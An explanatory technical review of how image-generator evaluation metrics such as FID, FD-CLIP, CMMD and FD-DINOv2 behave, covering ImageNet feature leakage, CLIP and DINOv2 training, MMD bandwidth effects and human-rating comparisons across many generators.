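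Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also traced the effect to the classifier's top-ranked classes. They recorded only the N most likely ImageNet classes for each image, without their exact probabilities, and reweighted the images to match how often these classes occurred together. FID fell sharply as N increased, while FD-CLIP stayed almost constant. Classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect. FID therefore depends largely on which few ImageNet classes an image most resembles, even when none of them describes its subject.

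*Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the class matching with a StyleGAN generator and a dozen encoders. FID fell by 5.7 per cent, from 2.81 to 2.65. The distance with a ResNet version of CLIP went from 10.34 to 10.36, which is within the noise. FD-SwAV was 0.13 both times, though rounding to two decimals could hide a change of a few per cent. The distances with ConvNeXt and RepVGG didn't change meaningfully either, even though both networks, like the one used for FID, were trained to recognise ImageNet's categories. So training on these labels doesn't make every network equally easy to manipulate this way.

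### What the replacements may miss

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose weights to lower FID and then checked FD-SwAV and FD-CLIP, but they did not run the reverse test of lowering FD-CLIP and checking whether FID and the images also improved. Their algorithm accepts any encoder's features, and they hoped others would use it to examine the alternatives to FID. The results show that ImageNet class statistics can change FID a lot and the other two scores much less, but they don't show what those two scores fail to measure.

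Self-supervised and CLIP encoders may have blind spots. In heatmaps that Yang and colleagues made from images of faces, SwAV and the ResNet version of CLIP also focused on objects such as hats and microphones. A score based on such an encoder can be hard to lower by matching Inception-V3's classes and still give little weight to the face.

The Fréchet distance misses differences between feature distributions that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, and no encoder can fix this. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that such differences are possible for any feature distribution with some spread and a finite covariance, so the problem also affects SwAV and CLIP features.

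Chen also exploited this weakness by starting from random noise and optimising the pixels of 512 small images until their Inception-V3 features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set. The small sample inflates the FID of the real photographs, while the noise could be fitted directly to the reference statistics. This attack is much stronger than resampling because it alters the images themselves. Resampling only chooses among images that a generator already makes, so it is closer to what could happen by accident.

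### Is FD-CLIP simply less sensitive?

FD-CLIP may also have changed little because it responds weakly to everything. In that case, a fall of 1 per cent could be as meaningful as a fall of 10 per cent in FID, and the resampled images might be better after all. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that FD-CLIP fell by about 40 per cent in another comparison, where the images visibly improved.

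That figure appears to come from two face generators with nearly the same FID but FD-CLIP values of 4.67 and 2.76. It shows that FD-CLIP can respond strongly to a visible difference in quality, but not how large an improvement a 4 per cent change represents, because switching generators changes far more than resampling one generator's output. On LSUN Places, where FD-CLIP fell by 11.1 per cent, the images may have improved a little, or CLIP's features may respond to some of the same objects as Inception-V3's. Human ratings could have helped distinguish these explanations.

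### The Projected GAN

The generator with the higher FD-CLIP was a Projected GAN. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) gave the discriminator, the second network in a GAN, image features from a fixed, pretrained network instead of raw images. They settled on EfficientNet-Lite1, an ImageNet classifier. Fixed random operations mix features from four of its layers, and four discriminators receive the mixed features. The mixing prevents any discriminator from relying on only a few features. The generator learns to produce images whose features the discriminators cannot distinguish from those of real photographs.

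The Projected GAN trained much faster than earlier GANs and lowered the best published FID on 22 datasets. For images of churches, it matched StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images instead of 88 million. But it was trained using an ImageNet classifier, and FID uses features from another one. Sauer and colleagues had avoided Inception networks for this reason, and in the *Supplementary Material for Projected GANs Converge Faster* they added distances in other feature spaces, including FD-SwAV and an FD-CLIP based on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They reported that these distances ranked the GANs as FID did on all datasets. In their tables, the Projected GAN always came first, but the two older GANs swapped places on a few datasets.

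They also ran a study with 28 participants who didn't know the method. For each dataset, a participant first saw real images and then compared three pairs of sheets, once for fidelity and once for diversity. Each sheet showed nine random samples from one of the three GANs or from the real data. The table gives the results for FFHQ. In the remaining comparisons, participants preferred the real photographs 61 per cent of the time for fidelity and 60 per cent for diversity.

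| FFHQ faces | StyleGAN2 with ADA | FastGAN | Projected GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 7.32 | 12.69 | 3.08 |
| FD-SwAV | 1.24 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| FD-CLIP | 10.3 | 19.23 | 7.55 |
| Share of fidelity wins | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of diversity wins | 24% | 4% | 12% |

(The main paper gives the Projected GAN's FID as 3.39, which leaves the ranking the same.)

On faces, all three distances put the Projected GAN first, but people clearly preferred StyleGAN2. If every participant judged all three pairs, StyleGAN2 won about 27 of the 84 fidelity comparisons and the Projected GAN about 4. Sauer and colleagues acknowledged that some faces had wrong proportions and artefacts "even at state-of-the-art FID". Over all ten datasets in the study, however, the Projected GAN won 25 per cent of the fidelity comparisons and StyleGAN2 15 per cent. StyleGAN2 was also ahead for fidelity on churches, street scenes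 and landscapes, but by no more than 7 percentage points.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two designs again on faces, this time with almost equal FIDs of 5.28 for a Projected GAN and 5.30 for StyleGAN2. Recall was also nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.46, so a difference in variety is unlikely to explain a difference in quality. The Projected GAN's faces had many more visible distortions, and its FD-CLIP was correspondingly worse, at 4.67 against 2.76 for StyleGAN2.

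### How both reports can hold

On faces, the Projected GAN had a better FD-CLIP score than StyleGAN2 in 2021 but a worse one in 2022, because the generators differed. Sauer and colleagues had stopped training their StyleGAN2 after 10 million images, when its FID was 7.32. They note that training on 25 million images had given StyleGAN2 an FID of 3.62. The 2021 comparison therefore set a Projected GAN with a very low FID against a StyleGAN2 with an FID more than twice as high.

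The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the ranks. In the 2021 results, the Projected GAN's FID was 58 per cent below StyleGAN2's, its FD-SwAV 31 per cent below and its FD-CLIP 27 per cent below. Percentages from different feature spaces are only roughly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if part of the lead existed only in FID. In the 2022 comparison, where the Projected GAN had no lead in FID, StyleGAN2 had the better FD-CLIP. The FD-CLIP values from the two years cannot be compared directly, because the two groups used different versions of CLIP (a ResNet-50 in 2021 and a vision transformer in 2022).

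This reconciles the two reports, but it does not show that FD-CLIP reliably predicts human opinion. In the 2021 comparison, FD-CLIP and FD-SwAV ranked the top two face generators in the opposite order to the participants, just as FID did. In the 2022 comparison, FD-CLIP's ranking matched the researchers' inspection of the samples and the earlier human study, which had used other versions of the generators. With only two generators to rank, a random ranking would match half the time, so this case is weak evidence that FD-CLIP ranks generators as people do. It is still good evidence that FID was too low for the Projected GAN.

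Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that information about ImageNet categories leaked from the pretrained network into the generator, which then reproduced the ImageNet-like aspects of the portraits especially closely. The resampling results make this plausible, but their comparison does not isolate the cause. Sauer and colleagues had found that on churches a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP gave an FID of 3.80, slightly better than the 4.40 from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so at least some of the benefit of pretrained features does not come from ImageNet labels.

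Pretrained discriminators can also improve images in ways that people notice. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) describes a method that adds pretrained networks to StyleGAN2 with ADA. For each of three datasets, 50 people saw pairs of images and picked the more realistic one. They picked the new method's image 53.8 per cent of the time for faces, 60.5 per cent for churches and 63.5 per cent for cats, consistent with its lower FID.

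### How later researchers used the warning

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID dependable for following the progress of one training run and for small changes such as tuning a model's settings. For the tuning, they cite conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. FID can mislead when the generators being compared differ in architecture or training, especially if one of them has learned from an ImageNet classifier. In that case they recommend confirming any gain with a Fréchet distance from an encoder not trained on ImageNet's labels, such as SwAV or CLIP.

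The warning had reached results tables by 2025, when *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* listed the scores of StyleGAN-XL, which builds on the Projected GAN, under the heading "With ImageNet feature leakage". *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), whose own method uses a classifier for guidance, rejects that description for a StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet itself. The objection is reasonable because the 2022 evidence concerned face generators, for which the ImageNet categories are mostly irrelevant, whereas a generator of ImageNet pictures is supposed to reproduce those categories. Yang and colleagues also found that human judgement agreed with the distances in placing StyleGAN-XL well ahead of BigGAN on ImageNet, so its lead was real, although its FID may still be somewhat inflated.

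*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a second distance, as recommended, giving FD-CLIP alongside FID for its one-step generator, D2O-F. It concludes that leakage doesn't explain the generator's performance. On ImageNet, D2O-F beats a rival called SiD on both scores, with an FID of 1.13 against 1.52 and an FD-CLIP of 0.51 against 0.75. On FFHQ faces, D2O-F's FID is 0.83 against 1.55, but the FD-CLIP values are practically equal, at 0.81 for D2O-F and 0.80 for SiD. FD-CLIP therefore doesn't confirm D2O-F's lead on faces, the images for which the original warning was strongest.

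Checking against FD-DINOv2 can also support an improvement in FID when the generator was trained to lower FID directly, which is when FID is most suspect. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) trained a diffusion-type generator this way, and its FID fell by 30.5 per cent and its FD-DINOv2 by 28.5 per cent.

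## CLIP features and the CMMD distance

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used FD-CLIP to check gains in FID. Other researchers have proposed using CLIP features for the main score, first with the usual Fréchet distance and later with a different distance, in a score called CMMD. They favor CLIP largely because it was trained on 400 million captioned images of all kinds, while Inception-V3 was trained on about a million images.

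### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same with text. Both vectors are scaled to length one, so their dot product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training uses batches of N image–caption pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original work. For each image, the networks have to pick out its own caption from all the captions in the batch, and for each caption its own image. If u_i is the vector of image i and v_i that of its caption, the loss is

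L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ) ) + log( exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j·v_i/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that image i gets the right caption, and the second is the probability that caption i gets the right image. The constant τ has the same role as in SwAV, but CLIP learns its value during training.

Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs, and a photograph of a dog has a dot product of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.23 with a caption about a bridge. At CLIP's starting value of τ = 0.07, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the right caption, which is a probability of 73 per cent and a negative logarithm of 0.31. If training widens the gap between the dot products to 0.14, the probability rises to 88 per cent and the negative logarithm falls to 0.13.

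CLIP's training loss rewards the image network only for information that helps match images to captions. Captions describe subjects and settings, and sometimes style. They rarely mention surface grain or whether the shadows are consistent, and "two men shaking hands" fits a picture equally well if one hand has six fingers. *Gram-MMD* (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026) argues that CLIP features therefore favour meaning over fine texture.

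Some of this detail may still survive. CLIP was trained to match each image to its caption from among more than 30,000, so small hints are useful, and some captions contain words like "blurry" or "oil painting". Its training also altered the images less than self-supervised methods usually do. The images were cropped at random but not blurred or shifted in colour, so the network was not directly taught to ignore such changes.

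### Outliers among generated animals

Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, compared CLIP with Inception-V3 on images unlike ImageNet's. They first used AFHQ Wild, a dataset of wild animal faces, and a StyleGAN2 with ADA trained on it. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of real photographs, generated 10,000 images, and ranked these by probability under the Gaussian. If the Gaussian summarizes realistic images well, the least probable images should be the worst.

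Many of the least probable images under CLIP features looked like anomalies, while most of those under Inception-V3 features looked like ordinary pictures of wild animals. Betzalel and colleagues saw similar results with dogs and celebrity portraits. They judged a small number of images themselves and ran no human study.

The test also measures something quite different from FD-CLIP. An image's probability under a Gaussian depends on (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the image's feature vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features. The inverse covariance gives extra weight to directions in which real images hardly vary. The Fréchet distance doesn't reweight directions this way, so an image can be an extreme outlier under the Gaussian and barely affect the score.

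Inception-V3 also has more features than CLIP, 2,048 compared with 512 for the version in this test. The procedure calls for 20,000 real photographs, but AFHQ contains only about 5,000 of wild animals, which is few for estimating and inverting a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix. Errors in this estimate may explain some of Inception-V3's odd outliers.

### How Gaussian are the features?

Betzalel and colleagues also tested how well the Gaussian in the Fréchet formula fits the features. Every projection of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian, so they projected the feature vectors onto a random direction, which reduces each image to a single number. They then used D'Agostino's K² test to check whether the asymmetry and tails of these numbers fit a bell curve. They repeated this for 1,000 random directions and averaged the p-values.

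| Images | Mean p, CLIP | Mean p, Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| AFHQ wild animals | 0.0162 | 4.07 × 10⁻¹⁹² |
| AFHQ dogs | 0.1893 | 1.40 × 10⁻³¹ |
| CelebA portraits | 0.0674 | 2.10 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 6.34 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| NotImageNet32 (synthetic) | 0.1328 | 0.0049 |

If the features were Gaussian, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. CLIP's averages are all well below that, so its features are not Gaussian, though they are closer to it than Inception-V3's. On ImageNet, Inception-V3's features failed the test in every direction, because a single p-value of 0.05 among the 1,000 would have raised the mean to at least 0.00005.

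This is a lenient test, because a projection sums hundreds of features, and such sums tend towards a bell curve even when the individual features do not. In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues instead tested whole feature vectors from COCO 30K, a set of 30,000 captioned everyday photographs that is the usual reference set for text-to-image models. Three multivariate tests rejected the hypothesis that Inception-V3's features are Gaussian, with p-values of practically zero, and CLIP's features also failed.

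Inception-V3's features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, partly because they can't be negative. The network applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while a Gaussian always includes some negative values. *M3-Score* (2026), which concerns synthetic medical images, lists this mismatch among the limitations of FID.

Betzalel and colleagues recommended replacing Inception-V3 with CLIP in FID, but the normality results support this only weakly. The results show that the Fréchet formula summarises CLIP features less badly, but an encoder with more Gaussian features doesn't necessarily measure image quality better. A network that ignored its input and produced Gaussian noise would pass all of the normality tests.

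### Maximum mean discrepancy

Even with a perfect encoder, the Fréchet distance would be zero between a standard normal distribution and a set of images split equally between −1 and +1, because both have mean 0 and variance 1. Jayasumana and colleagues built a two-dimensional version with four Gaussian clusters. They moved the clusters apart step by step and made each one narrower to keep the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from a single round Gaussian stayed at zero, while the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rose with every step.

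The MMD starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart they must be before the similarity drops noticeably. The squared MMD is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E is an average, x and x′ are two independent real images, and y and y′ are two independent generated ones. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the reverse also holds, and only identical distributions have an MMD of zero.

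For m real and n generated images, the estimate is

MMD² ≈ Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out each image's comparison with itself, which would always give 1. This makes the estimate unbiased, unlike FID. Over many repeated samples, it averages to the true value, however small the samples are.

The MMD between different distributions is guaranteed to be positive, but it can be very small. For the images at −1 and +1 and the standard normal, the formula gives 0.044 with a bandwidth of 1, but about 0.000000007 with a bandwidth of 10, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Shifting a standard normal distribution by one unit still gives about 0.01 with a bandwidth of 10, so a wide kernel remains sensitive to the mean but is almost insensitive to the shape. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based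 Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that the bandwidth needs to be chosen carefully for each dataset.

KID, which is older than CMMD, uses the kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of features. Expanding the cube shows that KID compares the averages of single features and of products of two or three features, so it misses differences that appear only in the averages of products of four or more.

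Betzalel and colleagues made a rare comparison of KID and FID against a known truth. They sampled 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model for which the probability of every image can be calculated exactly. They trained other models to imitate these images and used the KL divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from Image-GPT's. They then compared the ranking by KL divergence with each image metric's ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two rankings put more pairs of models in the same order. The correlation was 0.70 for FID and 0.78 for KID, but it rose to 0.79 for FID with more careful resizing and 0.81 for FID extrapolated to an unlimited number of images. On these images, correcting FID therefore worked at least as well as switching to KID.

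### CMMD and the human raters

CMMD is the squared MMD between the CLIP features of real and generated images, computed using a Gaussian kernel with σ = 10. Jayasumana and colleagues multiply it by 1,000 to make the values readable. They chose the largest public CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. The choice of version can matter, since the small CLIP-B/32 did poorly in a later test with human observers.

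The human evaluation used Muse, a text-to-image model from Google that builds a picture in several rounds of refinement. The full version ran 24 rounds at low resolution and 8 at high resolution. A shortened version stopped after 20 and 3, to make the pictures worse on purpose. Both versions generated an image for each of the 1,633 PartiPrompts, test prompts that range from simple objects to complicated scenes. Both started from the same random seeds, so the images in a pair had the same content and differed mainly in quality.

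Three paid raters saw each pair, without knowing its source, and chose the better-looking image or neither. A version won a pair if at least two raters preferred its image.

| | Full Muse | Shortened Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID, extrapolated to unlimited images | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The raters preferred the full version for about 1,510 of the 1,633 prompts, but the shortened version scored better on both forms of FID and KID. Only CMMD matched the raters' preference. The raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). Otani and colleagues found far lower agreement on image quality in their trial, which suggests that the difference between the two Muse versions was easy to see.

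This result is a convincing counterexample to FID. FID was better for every shortened version than for the full one, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of stopping point. It is weak evidence for CMMD, however, because it covers only two versions of one model. The comparison also didn't test diversity, because the seeds were matched, and the raters judged images made from PartiPrompts while the metrics used images made from COCO captions. Later researchers took on the harder test of comparing CMMD with preference votes for many different generators.

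The experiment also changed the encoder and the distance together. KID failed even though it is an MMD, so switching to an MMD was not enough on its own. Jayasumana and colleagues do not report FD-CLIP for the two versions or a Gaussian-kernel MMD on Inception-V3 features, either of which would have helped show which change mattered.

### Refinement, damage and sample size

Text-to-image models usually improve a picture over many steps, so a sensible metric should improve with them. Over the eight high-resolution rounds of Muse, CMMD fell steadily while FID rose. Jayasumana and colleagues also looked at the last five of 100 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CMMD fell at every step, while FID got worse over the last two. Both metrics had improved steadily in the early steps, when the images were still visibly noisy. No raters scored the individual steps. The improvement is plain in the published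 Muse examples, but the changes in the final Stable Diffusion steps are subtle, so the claim that each step is better is closer to an assumption there.

In the next test, Jayasumana and colleagues damaged finished images using a network called VQGAN. It encodes a picture as a grid of tokens, each taken from a fixed set of visual building blocks, and decodes the grid back into a picture. They replaced a random share of the tokens before decoding. Replacing a fifth of the tokens in Muse's images made them clearly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. They got the same result with images from Stable Diffusion, and FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when they started from real COCO photographs.

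These failures need not contradict the 2017 experiments in which FID rose with every kind of damage. Noise and blur alter pixels directly, and FID still responds to them. A wrong token produces a plausible patch of texture in the wrong place. CMMD rose with wrong tokens as well as with pixel damage, and Jayasumana and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* shows it increasing with blur, noise and JPEG compression.

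CMMD also needs fewer images. Jayasumana and colleagues scored a Stable Diffusion model on random samples of 5,000 to 30,000 images. FID needed more than 20,000 for a reliable value, while CMMD gave consistent values even for small samples. CMMD is also faster to calculate. For 30,000 images with 2,048 features each, the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds on their hardware and the MMD 0.07 seconds. Encoding the images adds about 2 seconds with either network, for a total of about 9 seconds for FID and 2 for CMMD. Generating fewer images probably saves more time than the faster calculation.

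### Why CMMD mostly compares averages

According to the supplement, the CLIP features are normalised to length one, so two of them are never more than 2 apart. With a bandwidth of 10, the quantity in the kernel's exponent, ‖x − y‖²/200, is therefore at most 0.02, and the kernel can only take values between 0.98 and 1.

Over such a short range, the exponential function is almost a straight line, and exp(−t) is close to 1 − t. For vectors of length one, ‖x − y‖² also equals 2 − 2x·y. Together these give

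k(x, y) ≈ 0.99 + x·y / 100

When this goes into the formula for the MMD, the constants cancel (0.99 + 0.99 − 2 × 0.99 = 0). The average dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their means. With μ₁ as the mean feature vector of the real images and μ₂ as that of the generated ones,

MMD² ≈ (μ₁·μ₁ + μ₂·μ₂ − 2μ₁·μ₂) / 100 = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 100

CMMD scores are multiplied by 1,000, which makes them about ten times the squared distance between the two mean vectors. The full Muse model scored 0.721, so its average CLIP vector was about 0.27 from the average for COCO photographs. For the shortened version, the distance was about 0.31.

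*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) proves a general form of this result. As the bandwidth σ grows, the squared MMD approaches ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² for any features with finite fourth moments, and differences in covariance affect only the terms of order 1/σ⁴.

CMMD's bandwidth of σ = 10 undercuts the main theoretical argument for its Gaussian kernel. The supplement defends the kernel by expanding it into an infinite series of powers of x·y, so that it can capture differences of any order. In the printed series, the first three powers have weights in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1.33, but that series leaves out the bandwidth. With the bandwidth included, the weights are about 1/100, 1/20,000 and 1/6,000,000. The first power compares means, and the later ones compare everything else. All the weights are positive, so MMD is still guaranteed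 to be positive for different distributions, but differences beyond the mean contribute very little to the score.

The squared distance between means is also the first term of the Fréchet formula, so apart from the factor of ten, CMMD is nearly the same as FD-CLIP computed on unit-length vectors without the covariance term. It avoids the Gaussian assumption mainly by leaving out the spread of the features. Its success with the Muse images must have come from the average CLIP vector, and is not evidence that the more flexible distance helped.

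The approximation also explains why Jayasumana and colleagues found that the bandwidth made little difference to the trends. Among wide bandwidths, going from 10 to 20 divides every score by about four and leaves their order almost unchanged. The approximation partly explains why small samples suffice, since a mean vector has only 768 entries for this CLIP model, while a covariance matrix has hundreds of thousands.

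### Lost diversity that leaves the average alone

Suppose that CLIP produced only three features, and that real images came in four equally common kinds with the vectors (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0.71, −0.71, 0), (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). A generator that produces only the first two kinds has lost half of the variety, but its mean is (0.71, 0, 0), the same as for the real images. CMMD is 0.006, a small fraction of the 0.23 that separated the two Muse versions. The Fréchet distance is 0.29, all of it from the covariance term. That is about four times the squared distance between means behind the full Muse model's score. In this case the Fréchet distance detects the missing images and CMMD barely does, even though only the Fréchet distance relies on the questionable assumption that the features are normally distributed.

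Real losses are rarely so balanced. A generator that stops producing dogs usually shifts the average away from dogs, which CMMD can detect. Also, because the feature vectors have unit length, their total variance is 1 − ‖μ‖², so the mean vector must get longer if all the images become more alike. For example, a fall in total variance from 0.5 to 0.4 lengthens the mean from 0.71 to 0.77, and if its direction stays the same, CMMD is about 0.05. That is detectable with enough images, but a modest difference in quality could easily outweigh it.

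Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured such effects on real features of music, audio and images, but did not test CMMD. One kernel they tested was a Gaussian whose bandwidth was the median distance between feature vectors, a common choice. CMMD uses a bandwidth of 10 on unit vectors, which are at most 2 apart, so its bandwidth is at least five times the median distance. CMMD should therefore depend on the mean even more than that kernel does.

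With 780 samples on each side, the median-bandwidth kernel detected a small shift of the mean in every run. A second test rotated the features around their mean, which changes how they vary together but not their mean or total variance. The kernel detected this rotation in only 3 of 20 runs on Inception-V3 features, although the rotation was at least as large as the shift by a standard measure of distance between distributions. With 10,000 images on each side, it detected the rotation every time. Using more images can therefore reveal a difference in how features vary together, but it doesn't give that difference more weight in the score.

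Radzikowski and Modrzejewski then simulated lost diversity by dividing the samples into ten clusters and removing half of the largest one. The median-bandwidth kernel and KID's kernel both detected the loss because the mean had shifted. After the shift was subtracted, both kernels mostly missed the remaining change. The Fréchet distance was not a dependable alternative. When they instead removed half of the cluster whose loss shifted the mean least, the Fréchet distance detected the change in only 1 to 4 of 20 runs, depending on the features.

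A narrower bandwidth would make CMMD more sensitive to spread. In the example with four kinds of image, reducing the bandwidth to 1 raises the score from 0.006 to about 39, while the contribution of a given shift in the mean grows less than 100-fold. But the results would no longer be comparable with published CMMD values, and a bandwidth can also be too narrow. With music and audio features, the narrowest bandwidth that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried failed to detect even the shift in the mean in most runs.

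### Images that are almost photographs

An average of caption-trained features may also be too coarse to separate good images from very good ones. Napolitano and Nguyen tested this on RAISE, a set of 480 generated images, each rated for realism by at least 23 people on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the images by rating into 24 groups of 20 and measured each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs. Up to a rating of about 60, CMMD fell as the images became more realistic. Above 60, the correlation between CMMD and rating was slightly positive but not significant. Their own metric, an MMD on texture statistics from the middle layers of a network, followed the ratings over the whole range.

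Groups of 20 images are very small, and a narrow range of ratings makes any correlation harder to find. The groups also differ in what their images show, which affects a distance based on content. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if CLIP features captured gross errors but missed fine texture. Comparisons between current generators fall at the upper end of the scale.

Napolitano and Nguyen's second example is less persuasive. With real driving scenes from the KITTI dataset as the reference set, CMMD was 0.494 for computer-rendered copies of such scenes and 0.517 for real photographs of cars in other settings. They count this as an error because the rendered images were closer to the reference set. But the renderings were designed to reproduce KITTI's scenes, and a distance between image sets should reflect content as well as realism. The example shows that CMMD shouldn't be read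 as a measure of realism when the two sets show different subjects.

Content and format can also affect comparisons between text-to-image models. The documentation of *cmmd-pytorch*, an unofficial version of the CMMD code, lists scores against COCO for several public models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a CMMD of 0.582, better than the 0.696 of SDXL, its higher-resolution successor. The documentation includes a possible explanation from CMMD's developers, who consider the small COCO photographs a poor reference set for models that produce high-resolution images.

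## A test of 41 generators against human observers

Most of the experiments described so far compared encoders without human raters, or used raters to compare only a few generators. In 2023, Stein and colleagues collected human judgements of 41 generators and used them to test the Fréchet distance with nine encoders. They recommended that DINOv2 replace Inception-V3 in all image metrics. Later papers, such as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), cite the study for the general claim that the distance correlates better with human judgement when it uses DINOv2. The results support the claim for ImageNet pictures and bedrooms, but not for portraits.

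### DINOv2, MAE and DreamSim

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and combines information from all of them. Its training involves two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. They receive different views of the same image, and the student learns to produce the teacher's output. As in SwAV, the output is a set of probabilities over learned prototypes. If p_T and p_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student, the loss is

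L = −Σ_k p_T,k log p_S,k

Training adjusts only the student to reduce this loss. The teacher's weights θ_T then move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S:

θ_T ← m θ_T + (1 − m) θ_S

The constant m is just below 1. If m is 0.99 and a weight is 1.00 in the teacher and 2.00 in the student, the update changes the teacher's weight to 1.01. The teacher is therefore an average of many recent versions of the student, which makes its output a steadier target. A balancing step like SwAV's prevents the teacher from giving the same output for every image.

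In DINOv2's second training task, the student has to predict the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher can see. This rewards features that describe each part of an image as well as its main subject. The version in the study, ViT-L/14, learned from 142 million images without labels or captions.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns from images with hidden patches, but it predicts the missing pixels, so it must represent texture and shape even where these do little to identify what the picture shows. The MAE in the study learned only from ImageNet photographs. A related encoder, data2vec, predicts features of the hidden patches instead of their pixels.

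DreamSim combines a DINO network and two versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that DreamSim captures layout, pose and content, while an older similarity measure mainly reflects colour and texture. Similarity differs from realism, since two badly distorted faces can look alike.

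The remaining encoders were Inception-V3, SwAV, a large version of CLIP, ConvNeXt (a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet) and SimCLRv2 (a contrastive encoder).

### How people judged the images

Of the 41 generators, 13 were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ portraits and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom, a set of bedroom photographs. Stein and colleagues left out any model that had learned from images outside its dataset. They collected 100,000 images from most of the generators and calculated 17 metrics.

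The human test followed the untimed version of a test that Zhou and colleagues designed in 2019, but showed each person twice as many images. A total of 1,036 people took part, with at least 25 judging each generator. After 40 practice images, each participant classified 100 real and 100 generated images, all from a single generator. Participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. The test paid them a base fee, plus a tenth of a penny for each correct answer. It produced about 207,000 responses, excluding practice.

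Telling people the right answers could have taught them to spot a generator's flaws, but in preliminary experiments, error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test.

Better generators also made people doubt real photographs more often. The real photographs came from the same pool of 2,000 for every bedroom generator. Participants misjudged 13.0 per cent of them when the generated images came from Diffusion-Projected GAN, but 33.4 per cent when the images came from the diffusion model ADM. The human error rate includes both real photographs judged to be generated and generated images judged to be real.

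### Where FID and the observers disagreed

Diffusion models had significantly higher human error rates than every other type of generator on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On portraits, diffusion models, GANs and transformers were statistically tied. The table lists the ImageNet results from most to least realistic, as judged by the participants. LDM, DiT and all versions of ADM are diffusion models.

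| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| ADM-G with upsampler | Diffusion | 26.9% | 4.75 | 111 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| ADM-G | Diffusion | 24.8% | 5.58 | 123 |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 22.3% | 9.71 | 304 |
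| GigaGAN | GAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228 |
| MaskGIT | Transformer | 18.3% | 5.63 | 214 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |

StyleGAN-XL fooled people least often despite having the second-best FID, while the strongly guided DiT fooled them most often with the worst FID. The mismatch was even clearer for bedrooms, where a Projected GAN and ADM had almost the same FID, at 2.23 and 2.20, but human error rates of 14.2 and 38.7 per cent respectively. Their FD-DINOv2 values were 636 and 60.

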